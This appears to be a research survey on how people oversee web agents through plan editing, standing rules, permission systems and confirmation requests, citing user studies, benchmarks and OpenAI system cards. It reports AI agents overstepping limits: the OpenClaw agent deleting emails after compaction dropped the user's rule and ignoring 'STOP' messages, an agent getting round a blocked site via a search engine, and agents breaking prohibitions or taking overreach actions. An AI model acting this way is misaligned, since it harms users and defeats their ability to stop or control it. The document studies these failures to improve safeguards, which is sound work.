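Twelve people with some experience of agents tried Magentic-UI for an hour. They ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes, and working out whether annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium would save a family money. Seven edited plans before the agents started, usually to add their own preferences. Four said Magentic-UI followed plans faithfully, but three were disappointed that it hadn't incorporated their changes. Five found the plans wordy, with several ideas in one step.

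When the agent looked up ticket prices for the aquarium task, it assumed that one participant didn't live in Washington State. The request hadn't mentioned residence, and someone reading a plan step such as "find the ticket prices" would have no reason to think of it. Participants pointed out that neither people nor agents are likely to foresee every decision before a task starts.

### Does editing the plan improve the result?

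*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited online. Each person did six everyday tasks with an agent running on GPT-3.5-turbo. The agent used simulated tools instead of websites, so the tasks involved no real money. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could approve or correct each action as the agent worked, some could do both, and some could do neither.

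He and colleagues expected both kinds of involvement to improve the results and to help people judge when to trust the agent. The experiment supported none of their four hypotheses. These are the shares of runs that ended correctly in four of the tasks and on average across all six:

| Task | Agent's original plan | Neither | Editing the plan | Approving actions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
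| Two currency exchanges | Flawed | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Setting alarms | Correct | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Return flight to Amsterdam | Correct | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

The differences between the averages were not statistically significant, but editing helped on some tasks and did harm on others. In the currency task, the plan put both exchanges into one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it left out an exchange. Users could fix this by splitting the step, but some didn't notice the problem, and few runs ended correctly even with editing.

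The alarm plan needed no changes. People edited it anyway, and made both the plan and the results significantly worse.

The plan for Japan was also correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Editing the plan couldn't prevent this mistake, but people had a chance to catch it when they approved each action. Across the study, 235 of the 717 runs with a top-rated plan ended in the wrong result. In almost half of those failures, the agent chose the right kind of action but got a detail wrong.

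People were also poor at recognising bad plans. Among those who couldn't edit, between 79% and 97% trusted each of the three flawed plans. He and colleagues suggest that the plans' clear, logical structure made them look right. One participant wrote that they mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine". Editing also increased mental demand and frustration, and lowered people's confidence in the plan.

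GPT-3.5-turbo is far weaker than today's models, so the error rates are out of date. Better models should make fewer mistakes in their plans, which would make editing less useful for correcting the agent. A careless edit can still spoil a good plan.

Mozannar and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they simulated the user with a language model. On 162 research questions, Magentic-UI's score rose from 30.3% to 51.9% when the simulated user had background notes on each question, including a plan written by a person. Planning doesn't explain the whole gain, because the simulated user could also help during the task and supplied the final answer in 18% of cases.

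The simulated user knew things that the agent didn't, while the participants in He and colleagues' study had only the task description, which the agent had too. A real traveller is somewhere in between, since they may know less than the agent about how a booking site works but they know whether they want insurance. This suggests that people should use the plan editor mainly to add preferences, as most people who edited plans in Magentic-UI did.

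He and colleagues also propose showing the agent's expected action beside each step of the plan. In the currency task, the user would then have seen two exchanges in the plan's text but only one among the actions beside it.

### Checking the page before and after each step

Michelson and colleagues leave the model less to decide by making the steps very small. In their framework, LEASH, a developer writes a program of "micro-tasks", each with a check before and after it. To log in, for example, the agent must first find a username box on the page. It then types the name and checks that the box contains it. If the agent is on the wrong page, or has typed the name into the password box, a check fails and the program stops.

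A language model still finds the box and types in it, so the program can keep working after a redesign that would break a script. Unlike MIWA and VAL, LEASH supports conditions as well as loops.

The researchers used LEASH to screen papers submitted to the *Journal of AI Research*. The agent logs in to the live site and checks that each submission is a PDF in the right format, that the authors' names match, and that the authors have answered three questions. It writes its verdict and reasons in a spreadsheet, and a person confirms the verdict before rejecting a paper or sending it for review. Between 19 October and 3 November 2025, nine of the agent's 91 verdicts were wrong.

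Some of those errors show that a model can go beyond its instructions even within a small task. Its instructions were to check whether the authors had answered the questions, without judging the quality of the answers, but it judged them anyway. In one case it objected that an author had listed three related papers without explaining how the new one differed.

For the Lisbon booking, a developer could add a check before the "Pay" button that compares the total with the fare. This would catch the insurance but not the marketing consent, which would need its own check. Developers also can't yet use LEASH to state what the agent must never do, though Michelson and colleagues plan to add a way to do this.

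### Who reviews a program the user did not write?

With LEASH, a developer writes the program and a person confirms the outcome. *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) describes agent skill induction, a method in which agents write, test and store programs without asking anyone.

The agent first attempts a task with ordinary clicks and typing. If a language model judges the attempt successful, the system turns useful parts of it into short Python functions, such as one that searches a shop for any product. The agent then repeats the task using the new functions. The system keeps a function if the agent used it, every use of a new function changed the page, and the language model again judges the task complete.

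On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of websites, an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 32.7% of tasks without stored skills, 36.3% with skills stored as text, and 40.4% with skills stored as programs. The programs also saved steps, because one function can replace several clicks. Some programs didn't transfer to other sites. A function that sorted products through a dropdown menu didn't work on Target's website, where sorting opens a sidebar.

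The tests reject many functions, but they check whether a function works, not whether the user would approve of everything it does. A function that books a flight and presses "Continue" with the insurance box ticked would pass, because the agent used it, the page changed and the flight was booked. Testing it on a live site would also book the flight a second time. Wang and colleagues built the agent's skills on copies of websites, and left purchases and password changes out of their tests on real ones.

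A developer could notice the missing step in the Python, but only the user knows whether they want insurance, and most users can't read Python. An explanation like MIWA's would let them read the function, but it would still describe the click as "Click CONTINUE". To judge that step, the user would need to see the page as it looked when the agent clicked the button, including the ticked box.

Reviewing a program once may not be enough either, since the site can change after the user approves the program. Magentic-UI lets people inspect a saved plan before they run it again, but Mozannar and colleagues left saved plans out of their user study because it was too short to test them. The study did not test whether people reread a plan that worked last time.

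## Standing rules set by the user in advance

A standing rule such as "never buy extras" applies to every task and site, unlike a saved program, which covers one task. The user can allow a type of action, forbid it, or require the agent to ask first, without knowing in advance that a particular site will offer insurance.

A standing rule can be a sentence in the agent's prompt. The model then reads it along with the task and the page, and may fail to follow it. A rule can also be a check in the software that carries out the model's actions. If the model chooses a forbidden action, the software doesn't perform it. The user may type the same words in both cases, so they may not know which kind of rule they have.

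### The deleted emails

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, connected her email to OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer. In posts reproduced on Willison's blog (2026), she wrote that she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting emails anyway. Her screenshot shows her typing "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the agent kept running commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

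The story rests on Yue's own account, and reports differ on how much she lost. Goldman (2026) wrote in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the agent deleted Yue's entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete emails. One command in the screenshot targets everything older than 15 February that isn't on a list of emails to keep.

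The same instruction had worked for weeks in a small test inbox. Yue explained that her real inbox was large enough to trigger *compaction*. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session gets too long, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary. In Yue's case, the summary left out her instruction.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, re-created the situation with an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They asked it to suggest emails to delete and told it not to act until they said so. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, they sent a message such as "continue", which didn't authorise any deletions, and the agent deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary left out the rule.

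Summaries tend to preserve the goal and the progress so far, because the agent needs both to continue. They can omit a rule against deleting emails, because the agent can continue without it. *Lost in Context Compaction* also describes storing the user's rules separately and adding them back after each summary, which preserved over 90% of them.

The model can break the rule even when the rule is in its context. When Wang and colleagues repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions.

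More recent agents also lose rules. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) describes tests in which agents had to remember three rules. On average, they had lost about one after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. The agents could recover their progress by rereading their files, but the rules existed only in the conversation. A web agent on a long task is likely to face the same problem, since every page it visits adds text to the conversation.

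A rule in the prompt is still much better than none. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), adding the rules to the prompt cut violations from 286 to 122 in 300 risky cases. The benefit depended heavily on the model. With the rules added, Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke them in 15 of its 60 cases, and the much smaller GPT-5.4 nano broke them in 51 of its 60.

### How well web agents follow rules in a prompt

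*ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents follow standing rules on websites. It attaches 3,057 rules to 375 tasks in three web applications, used for managing code, an online shop and customer records. One rule requires the agent to ask before deleting a customer's record, and another forbids it from inventing missing details, such as an email address.

The benchmark ranks instructions by their source. An organisation's rules come first, then the user's standing preferences, then the instructions for the current task. For example, an agent should keep a new code repository private if the company requires it, even if the user asks for a public one.

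The benchmark's ranking of standing rules above new requests makes sense for an employer's rules but less so for a user's own. Suppose a user has a standing rule against extras and then writes, "Book the Lisbon flight, and add insurance this time." Under this ranking, the agent should follow the old rule, although the user is clearly making a deliberate exception.

Levy and colleagues score agents on "completion under policy". Let C be 1 if the agent completes a task and 0 if it doesn't, and let V be the number of times it breaks a rule along the way. The score for the task is:

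score = C if V = 0, and 0 otherwise

The benchmark then averages the scores over all tasks. An agent that completes ten tasks but breaks a rule in four of them gets credit for six. An agent that refuses to do anything gets no credit, even though it breaks no rules.

Three agents, all running on GPT-4o, completed an average of 24.3% of the tasks, but only 15.0% without breaking a rule. About 38% of the completed tasks therefore involved at least one violation. Agent Workflow Memory had the highest completion rate, but it completed 33.8% of the tasks overall and 20.0% without breaking a rule. It failed 37 times to ask for consent.

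Scores also fell as the number of rules rose. Completion under policy was 18.2% on tasks with one rule and 7.1% on tasks with five or more, while completion without regard to the rules hardly changed. The software repeated the rules with every page description, so the agents still had them. Some of the drop is arithmetic, since an agent that follows each of five rules 95% of the time, independently of the others, will follow all five only 77% of the time.

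Levy and colleagues gave each agent three attempts at a task and counted the task as complete if any attempt succeeded. This scoring is generous, since the agents succeeded on all three attempts in only 2% to 5% of tasks. But the benchmark checks whether an agent asked for consent by comparing its message with a set wording, so it could penalise an agent that asked in very different words.

GPT-4o is also far behind current models. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tested newer ones on business tasks, using software tools instead of clicks:

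| Model | Completed tasks without prohibitions | Completed tasks with prohibitions | Broke no prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 86.7% | 73.3% | 93.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.2% | 67.3% | 89.7% |

The two sets of tasks were different, so the prohibitions may not explain the whole drop in completion. These models usually obeyed (last column), but Claude Opus 5 broke a prohibition in about one task in fifteen and GPT-5.6 Sol in about one in ten, which are high rates for a rule such as "never spend money".

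### Matching a rule to an action

A check outside the model still works after the model has lost the instruction, but the software that enforces a rule such as "never spend money" has to recognise which actions spend money.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built a system that lets users set standing rules for an agent's use of tools. A tool here is an operation that an online service offers to agents, such as sending an email or deleting a file. Each tool has a name, a description and a list of the inputs it accepts.

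When the agent connects to a service, a language model reads this information and labels each tool by what it does, whether it handles sensitive data, and whether it affects other people, money or the physical world. When the agent later tries to use a tool, ordinary code looks up the labels and applies the user's rules to run the action, hold it for approval or block it. If several rules apply, the strictest one wins. If the labels are uncertain, the system prompts the user.

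To test the labelling, Yan had three people label 120 tools, including many that were ambiguous or could do serious harm. Yan used 20 to refine the model's instructions and the other 100 for the test. The model agreed with the people on the main action for 90.0% of the 100 test tools, and on the complete set of actions for 69.0%. Simpler methods did worse. For example, searching for words such as "delete" matched the people's complete set of actions for 43.3% of all 120 tools, compared with 72.5% for the model.

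Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The system failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rules should have blocked, and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the missed tools to 11%, but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. Asking the user didn't help more because the model was often confident when it was wrong.

The labels also sometimes changed between runs. Yan had the model label ten difficult tools ten times each, and five did not always receive the same action labels. Ten clear tools received the same labels every time.

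Because Yan chose difficult tools on purpose, 14% is probably higher than the rate users would see in practice, but the test included no tools with deliberately misleading descriptions. The system labels each tool, not each use of it, so it can't distinguish a harmless use of a general-purpose tool from a risky one. Yan concludes that the labelling isn't reliable enough to be a security barrier on its own.

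### Why clicks are harder to control

A tool for deleting emails usually has a name like "delete_email", but a web agent uses the same action, a click, to open an email or delete one. In *ceLLMate*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) point out that a rule about where the agent may click would be meaningless, because clicking the same point on the screen can do different things depending on the site, its current state and the size of the window.

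Iqbal (2026) notes in *What It Is, Not What It Says* that neither an element's type in the page code nor the accessibility tree always shows what the element does. A script can make a plain box act as a button, and a form can contain a hidden field that is missing from the tree but is sent to the site with the other fields.

Blocking one route to an action may leave others open. When Meng and colleagues stopped an agent from going directly to the website Hacker News, it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

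The system ceLLMate checks the request the browser sends to the website after a click. On Amazon, for example, placing an order always sends the same kind of request, whatever steps the agent took. If the user has set a limit of $50, ceLLMate reads the total from the checkout page and blocks the request if the total is higher. It can also count orders, which stops an agent from getting around the limit by placing two $49 orders.

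For this to work, someone has to write a map of the site that lists its requests and explains what they do. Meng and colleagues expect websites to provide these maps, since they already publish similar files for search engines and have an interest in protecting their users. That is plausible for account security but less so for preselected insurance, because a travel site that profits from it has little reason to help agents refuse it. ceLLMate adds no protection for actions missing from the map.

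On the Lisbon site, a €90 limit would stop the €98 payment. The same request might contain both the passenger's name and the marketing consent, so a rule against giving that consent would need a map that identifies the consent field.

A second model can also check each action before the browser performs it. *PolicyGuard-4B*, a small model described in *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025), blocked 72% of a web agent's actions that would have broken a rule. The share of tasks that the agent completed without breaking a rule rose from 10.2% to 16.3%. The checker can still misjudge actions, and in a separate test, 90.3% of its errors were violations that it missed.

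### What rules people choose

Even if software could match every rule to the right actions, users would still have to choose useful rules. Yan tested this with 113 people in the US who didn't work in the software industry, and assigned the actions to categories in advance so labelling errors couldn't affect the results.

Each participant supervised an assistant through a simulated day of sorting email, getting to the airport and finishing the plans for a trip. The assistant followed a script of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were *overreach*, meaning actions or uses of data that went beyond the task the user gave. For example, the assistant tried to add travel insurance for $12 and to read the user's bank transactions to help with the trip budget.

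One group of participants approved or refused every action. For another group, a language model had reviewed the actions beforehand. It let eight run automatically and sent the other ten, including all seven overreach actions, to the participant.

Before the day began, the last group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five necessary actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

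| | Approving every action | Model review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests for approval per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who set their own rules blocked the smallest share of overreaching actions. After statistical adjustment, that share was 20.1 percentage points lower than among people who were asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was also 14.5 points lower than in the model-review group, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups allowed most of the necessary actions.

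The rules reduced the number of requests, but the study didn't show a reliable saving in total time compared with approving every action. Yan expects the rules to save more time with longer use, because people would set them once and benefit every day.

The rules blocked so little because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". The assistant attempted 245 overreach actions in total. The "never" rules blocked 31, and the "allow" rules let 15 run. The "ask" rules sent the remaining 199 to the participants, who approved 133 of them. These made up most of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead.

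When participants with their own rules received a request, they were more likely to approve it than people in the other groups. This was true of all seven overreach actions:

| Share of requests approved | Approving every action | Model review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Read bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
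| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |

The groups aren't fully comparable here, because participants who had chosen "never" for private information received no request about bank transactions. Part of the last column therefore leaves out the cautious people. This can't account for the whole difference, since even if every action settled by a "never" or "allow" rule counted as a refusal, the group with rules would have approved 54% of the overreach, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action and 46% in the model-review group. The cause of the remaining difference can't be determined from this study.

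### The gap between preferring and committing

Yan interprets the results as showing a gap between having a preference and committing to a rule. Users who choose "ask" express a preference for deciding case by case. Choosing "allow" or "never" commits the user to a decision on cases they haven't seen yet, so they have to accept that the rule will sometimes be wrong.

The spending category shows how hard that can be. Setting it to "allow" would have let the agent buy the insurance and the lounge pass, while "never" would have blocked the ride to the airport. A spending limit high enough for the ride would also have allowed both extras, which cost less. The user would have needed a rule about the purpose of the purchase, such as "only buy what I asked for", which is harder for software to check than a price.

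People had reasons besides broad categories to choose "ask". Both actions in the private-information category were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without interfering with the tasks. Yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and 10 chose "never". Participants could not know in advance what the assistant would try to read, so it was reasonable to put off the decision.

Participants also often didn't set a matching rule even when their preferences seemed clear. Before the task, they said how they would want the assistant to handle two examples from each category. In 22 cases, someone in the rules group answered "allow" to both examples or "never" to both, but they set the matching rule in only 11 of those cases.

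In 56 cases, an "ask" rule made the assistant request approval for a kind of overreach that the participant had earlier said it should never take. Participants approved 24 of these requests. Some may have changed their minds for good reasons, for instance because $12 seemed a fair price for insurance. Yan still counts the approved actions as overreach because the task didn't call for them.

Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, with no reliable differences between groups, even though some groups let through more overreach than others.

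The experiment leaves several things uncertain. The day was simulated, so nobody lost money or exposed real messages. Participants took about 11 minutes on average, too short to show how approval fatigue would develop over weeks. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group after random assignment had ended. The result was similar among the 94 people originally assigned at random, but only 16 of them had set their own rules.

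The assistant also used tools instead of clicking through websites, and it described each action in plain words, such as "Add $12 travel insurance to your trip". On a real booking page, a request to approve a click on "Continue" might not mention the insurance, so people could well block even fewer actions.

### Conleash: reusing an approval within limits

Yan suggests that a system could turn a user's repeated decisions into narrower rules. For example, after the user has approved several messages to the same person, the system could offer to allow future messages to that person without asking, but keep asking about everyone else.

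Conleash, a system for agents that use tools, similarly creates rules from single approvals (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026, *Options, Not Clicks*). Many such agents offer an "Always Allow" button, which permits every later use of the same tool. A user who clicks it to let an agent search a sales folder for prices may also be letting it search every private file on the computer.

Conleash describes each tool use by the data's source, destination and sensitivity, and by what the tool does with the data, such as reading, writing or deleting it. When it asks for approval, it offers both narrower and broader permissions. In the sales example, the user might allow the agent to read only the current file or any file in the same folder.

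The approval then becomes a rule. Later actions within the limits on all four points run without another request for approval. If the agent tries to search the whole computer, Conleash requests approval again. A language model describes the actions, but fixed logic compares them with the limits, so the agent can't bypass a rule by generating a persuasive argument.

Users can also write prohibitions in plain language, such as "never send files outside /project/ to external recipients". A model translates each one into a formal rule, and the system tests the rule on examples before accepting it. Conleash tracks sensitive data from step to step, so if the agent compresses a private file into an archive and then tries to email it, Conleash can still block the email. An earlier "Always Allow" doesn't override a prohibition.

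The researchers replayed 50 real work sessions from six software developers, in which agents went beyond an earlier approval 291 times. Conleash caught 278 of these cases, while ordinary "Always Allow" permissions caught none. The researchers identified the cases using Conleash's own definition of a limit, so the test measures how well Conleash applies that definition, not whether users would have objected to each action.

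In a test of Conleash, 16 people each did nine tasks, six of which compared it with ordinary permission buttons. Participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with Conleash and in 13.3% with the ordinary buttons. Every lasting permission in Conleash had limits, whereas the ordinary ones covered the whole tool. Earlier approvals let 41.9% of the agent's actions run without another request.

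In the other three tasks, participants wrote their own prohibitions. Conleash correctly translated and enforced 45 of the 48, but failed on vague ones such as "don't touch my photos". Fifteen participants preferred Conleash to the ordinary buttons, and one had no preference.

These results suggest that people commit to a standing rule more readily when they see a real action and can choose how far the permission extends. In Yan's study, participants had to choose one answer for all spending or all private information before the assistant had done anything. But the two studies differed in many other ways. The Conleash researchers recruited their 16 participants through university departments and LinkedIn, and nine of the 16 used AI agents every day. The Conleash study measured which permissions people chose and how they felt about them, but didn't report how much overreach participants allowed.

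Conleash would need different limits for shopping. Its description of an action can't include a price or what the user is buying, and its rules can't include a time limit such as "allow for today". It would probably treat booking the Lisbon flight with insurance the same as booking it without, since both send the user's details to an outside website.

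## Asking for confirmation before an action

Under a standing rule of "ask", the most common choice in Yan's study, the agent must still work out which clicks the rule covers. Before each click, it can go ahead, ask the user, or refuse. If it wrongly goes ahead, the user can't object beforehand.

The agent can also ask when it doesn't need to. An agent that asked before every action would never buy anything without permission, but the user would have to approve dozens of scrolls and searches to get one flight, and booking it themselves would be quicker.

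### When is asking worth the interruption?

A simple rule compares the average loss from acting with the cost of asking. It uses three quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the action is wrong, meaning that the user would refuse it if they understood it
- *L* is the loss if the agent performs the wrong action
- *C* is the cost of asking, which is mostly the user's time

If the agent acts without asking, the average loss is *p* × *L*. If it asks, and the user catches every mistake, the only cost is *C*. The agent should therefore ask when:

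*p* × *L* > *C*

Suppose that answering a request takes 30 seconds and that the user values their time at €24 an hour. Each request then costs €0.20. The other numbers in this example are also invented:

| Action | Chance it is wrong | Loss if wrong | Average loss | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scroll down | 10% | €0.01 | €0.001 | No |
| Search for flights | 5% | €0.40 | €0.02 | No |
| Buy a non-refundable ticket | 2% | €80 | €1.60 | Yes |

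The agent should ask before buying the ticket, even though this is the least likely of the three actions to be wrong. With these figures, asking is worthwhile if the agent would otherwise buy the wrong ticket at least once in 400 purchases. The scroll is the most likely to be wrong, but a wrong scroll wastes only a second.

The payment step is also a good place to catch earlier mistakes. If the agent has chosen a date, an airport, a fare and a passenger, each with a 1% chance of error, there is about a 4% chance that at least one is wrong. A single confirmation request before payment lets the user check all four. However, it comes too late to prevent earlier actions, such as giving the site the passenger's date of birth or registering a new account.

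Asking is less valuable when users miss some mistakes. In Yan's experiment, people who were asked to approve every action blocked about 60% of the overreach. If a user catches 60% of wrong tickets, asking about the €80 ticket saves €0.96 on average, still well above the €0.20 cost of interrupting them. Asking about a €15 ticket would save €0.30 if the user caught every mistake, but only €0.18 at a 60% catch rate, which is less than the interruption costs.

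The rule compares acting with asking, but the agent may have a better option than either. For example, when it finds a pre-ticked box for marketing emails, it can untick the box instead of accepting the emails or asking the user.

An agent can't measure any of the three quantities reliably. If it has misread which Friday the user meant, it will be confident about the wrong date, so it will underestimate *p* when a question would help most. *L* varies between users, since the same wrong flight might cost one person €80 and make another miss an important meeting. *C* depends on how soon the user can answer. If they are asleep, a request could hold up the booking until morning, when the cheap fare may have gone. Each request can also make the user less careful with later ones.

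### Losses other than money

A price gives the agent at least a rough value for *L*, but many harmful actions have no price. *From Interaction to Impact* (Zhang, Schoop and colleagues, 2024) presents a taxonomy of the effects of actions in mobile apps. It covers effects on the user and on other people, how easily the user can reverse an action, and whether traces remain after a reversal.

An agent has reason to ask for confirmation even when a page has an "undo" button, because undoing an action may not reverse all its effects. If the agent sends a message to the wrong person, the user may be able to delete it, but the recipient may have already read it or may see a notice that it was deleted. If the agent opens an unwanted account with a travel site, the user can close the account, but the company may keep their details. A refundable booking can tie up the user's money for days after they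 cancel.

In OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the company describes sorting tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse it. It also tested the agent on 100 requests that resembled what it expected from users, such as shopping and managing email, with the safeguards turned off. The agent made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Users could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were harder to reverse or possibly severe:

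- an email to the wrong recipient
- two cases of removing labels from many emails at once
- a medication reminder with the wrong date
- a food delivery order with the wrong item

Only the food order involved a purchase. If the agent had asked for confirmation only before spending money, the user would have had no chance to stop the other four actions. The medication reminder could have been the most harmful, although creating a reminder is free and looks routine.

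### Lists, guards and risk predictors

An agent can't calculate the rule exactly, so designers use simpler methods. The simplest is a fixed list of action types, such as purchases, messages and deletions. The agent asks for confirmation only before actions on the list.

Users can learn what to expect from a fixed list, but the list doesn't account for the details of each action. If it includes purchases, the agent asks before buying a €2 coffee just as it does before booking a €2,000 holiday. If it includes deletions, the agent asks before deleting a draft it just created by mistake. If it leaves out calendar changes, the agent will set the medication reminder without asking. As with standing rules, the software also has to work out which clicks perform a listed action.

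In Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype with the plan editor, each type of action is labeled as always, maybe or never irreversible. The action guard asks the user to approve actions in the "always" class and lets those in the "never" class run. For an action in the "maybe" class, a language model judges whether that particular case needs the user's approval.

Labelling actions in advance saves the model from examining every scroll. Clicks are harder to label this way, and web agents act mostly by clicking, so the quality of the guard depends heavily on the model's judgement. If the model overlooks a ticked insurance box above a "Continue" button, the agent will click the button without asking the user to confirm.

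Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI's safety against hostile content, such as prompt injections. They tested the guard together with other protections, including an isolated browser environment, so the results can't show how much of the safety came from asking the user. The tests also don't measure how often the guard would let through an ordinary mistake, such as buying a ticket for the wrong Friday.

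Another approach is to train a model to predict how risky each action is. For *WebGuard* (2025), Zheng, Liao and colleagues collected thousands of actions from real websites, and people labelled each one as safe, low risk or high risk. Leading models at the time missed many high-risk actions. After training on the labels, a small model found many more of them but still missed some.

A risk label describes what an action can do, so it helps in estimating *L*. It is much less useful for estimating *p*, which depends on what the user asked for. Paying for a flight is risky whether or not the agent has chosen the right one. A system that relies on risk alone will ask for confirmation either way, while one that also compares the action with the request could ask more urgently when the dates don't match.

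Website owners could make it easier to tell which actions need confirmation by declaring what their buttons do. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to online services, lets a service mark a tool as read-only or destructive. Under the protocol's specification, developers should not rely on these marks if they don't trust the service. The site maps that Meng and colleagues proposed for ceLLMate would identify the requests that place an order or change an account.

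Declarations have the same weakness as those maps, since a shop may leave out the extras it profits from. An agent can still ask for confirmation when a site marks a button as a purchase, but it should check for itself when the site marks a button as harmless.

### Training the agent to ask

OpenAI wrote a policy covering 20 categories of risky action and trained Operator to recognise these actions and ask the user before completing one. OpenAI's examples are sending an email, making a purchase and deleting a calendar event. The policy ruled out some tasks altogether, such as buying or selling stocks, and the model had to refuse them even if the user was willing to approve each step.

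A confirmation can be useful even after an explicit instruction. In one of OpenAI's examples, the user tells Operator to delete all the emails under the label "GitHub Notifications". Operator selects them and asks whether it should proceed. The user has already authorised the deletion, but the agent may have selected the wrong emails, and the pause gives the user a chance to notice. Operator's message doesn't include a count or list of the emails, so the user has to check them in the browser.

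Training has an advantage over a fixed list, because the model can learn to recognise a purchase on a site that wasn't in its training data. But if OpenAI finds that its agents should ask before creating an account, it has to retrain the model.

In March 2026, according to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI stopped training the model on a single built-in confirmation policy and trained it to follow a written one instead. The model receives this policy with its other instructions. OpenAI sets the part that covers high-risk actions across its platform, and developers who build on the model can add a policy for their own products.

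OpenAI can now correct the platform policy quickly when it finds a problem, and developers can adapt the agent to their own work. One company might want an agent that manages customer records to ask for confirmation before every message to a customer, while another might want it to ask only before changing a contract. The two agents would stop at different points even though they run on the same model, so a person who moves from one to the other may wrongly assume that the new agent will ask at the same points.

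OpenAI also said that the new method would make it possible for users to adjust the policy, for example to make it stricter in some areas. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4, only it and the developer could change the policy.

### How often do OpenAI's agents ask?

*Confirmation recall* is the share of actions needing confirmation that the agent asks about before acting. If ten actions in a test need confirmation and the agent asks before nine of them, its recall is 90%.

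OpenAI tested the first Operator on 607 tasks and reported a recall of 92%. In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) repeated the test on a version of Operator that ran on its o3 model, and reported 94%. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), from July, the figures for the same two agents are slightly lower:

| Agent | Confirmation recall |
|---|---|
| First Operator | 90.8% |
| o3 Operator | 92.1% |
| ChatGPT agent | 91.0% |

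OpenAI doesn't explain the difference from its earlier figures. It calls ChatGPT agent's 91.0% recall an underestimate because many of the apparent failures were errors in the test. If half of those failures were test errors, recall would be 95.5%.

ChatGPT agent did much better on critical actions. It asked for confirmation before 100% of financial transactions, 100% of permission changes (such as those on a shared document) and 99.9% of high-stakes messages.

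The agent therefore almost always asked before spending money, and most of its misses must have involved other kinds of action. Four of the five most serious errors in Operator's test also didn't involve spending money. The email to the wrong recipient might count as a high-stakes message, depending on its contents, but removing email labels or setting a reminder probably wouldn't count as critical.

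A recall of 91% sounds high, but many tasks include more than one consequential action. Say an agent arranges a trip in which five actions need confirmation: it opens an account, books a flight, reserves a hotel, emails a colleague and changes a calendar. If each has a 91% chance of a confirmation, and the misses are independent, the chance that the agent asks all five times is:

0.91 × 0.91 × 0.91 × 0.91 × 0.91 ≈ 0.62

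The agent would ask for every confirmation it should on about 62% of such trips and miss at least one on the other 38%. With a recall of 95.5%, it would ask for all of them on about 79% of trips.

Misses probably aren't independent, though. An agent that doesn't recognise one calendar change as consequential is likely to miss the next one too. Misses would then be concentrated in fewer tasks, so more than 62% of the tasks would have none. But a user who often asks for calendar changes could get almost no protection for them. Overall recall doesn't show this because it combines all the categories.

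When an agent fails to ask for confirmation, it does harm only if the action is wrong. Most of the time, the agent will book the right hotel without asking, and the user may not notice that it should have asked.

OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%. It doesn't explain the calculation, but the estimate is close to the agent's recall of 92%, as one would expect if users caught every mistake they were asked about. If users caught only 60%, as in Yan's experiment, confirmations would prevent about 55% of the harm.

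### Results from 2026

For GPT-5.4, OpenAI introduced a new version of its confirmation test, with separate scores for financial transactions, high-stakes communication and general confirmations. It used the same three categories for the next model in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). These are the scores as percentages:

| Model | Financial transactions | High-stakes communication | General confirmations |
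|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 99% | 99% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 98% | 94% |

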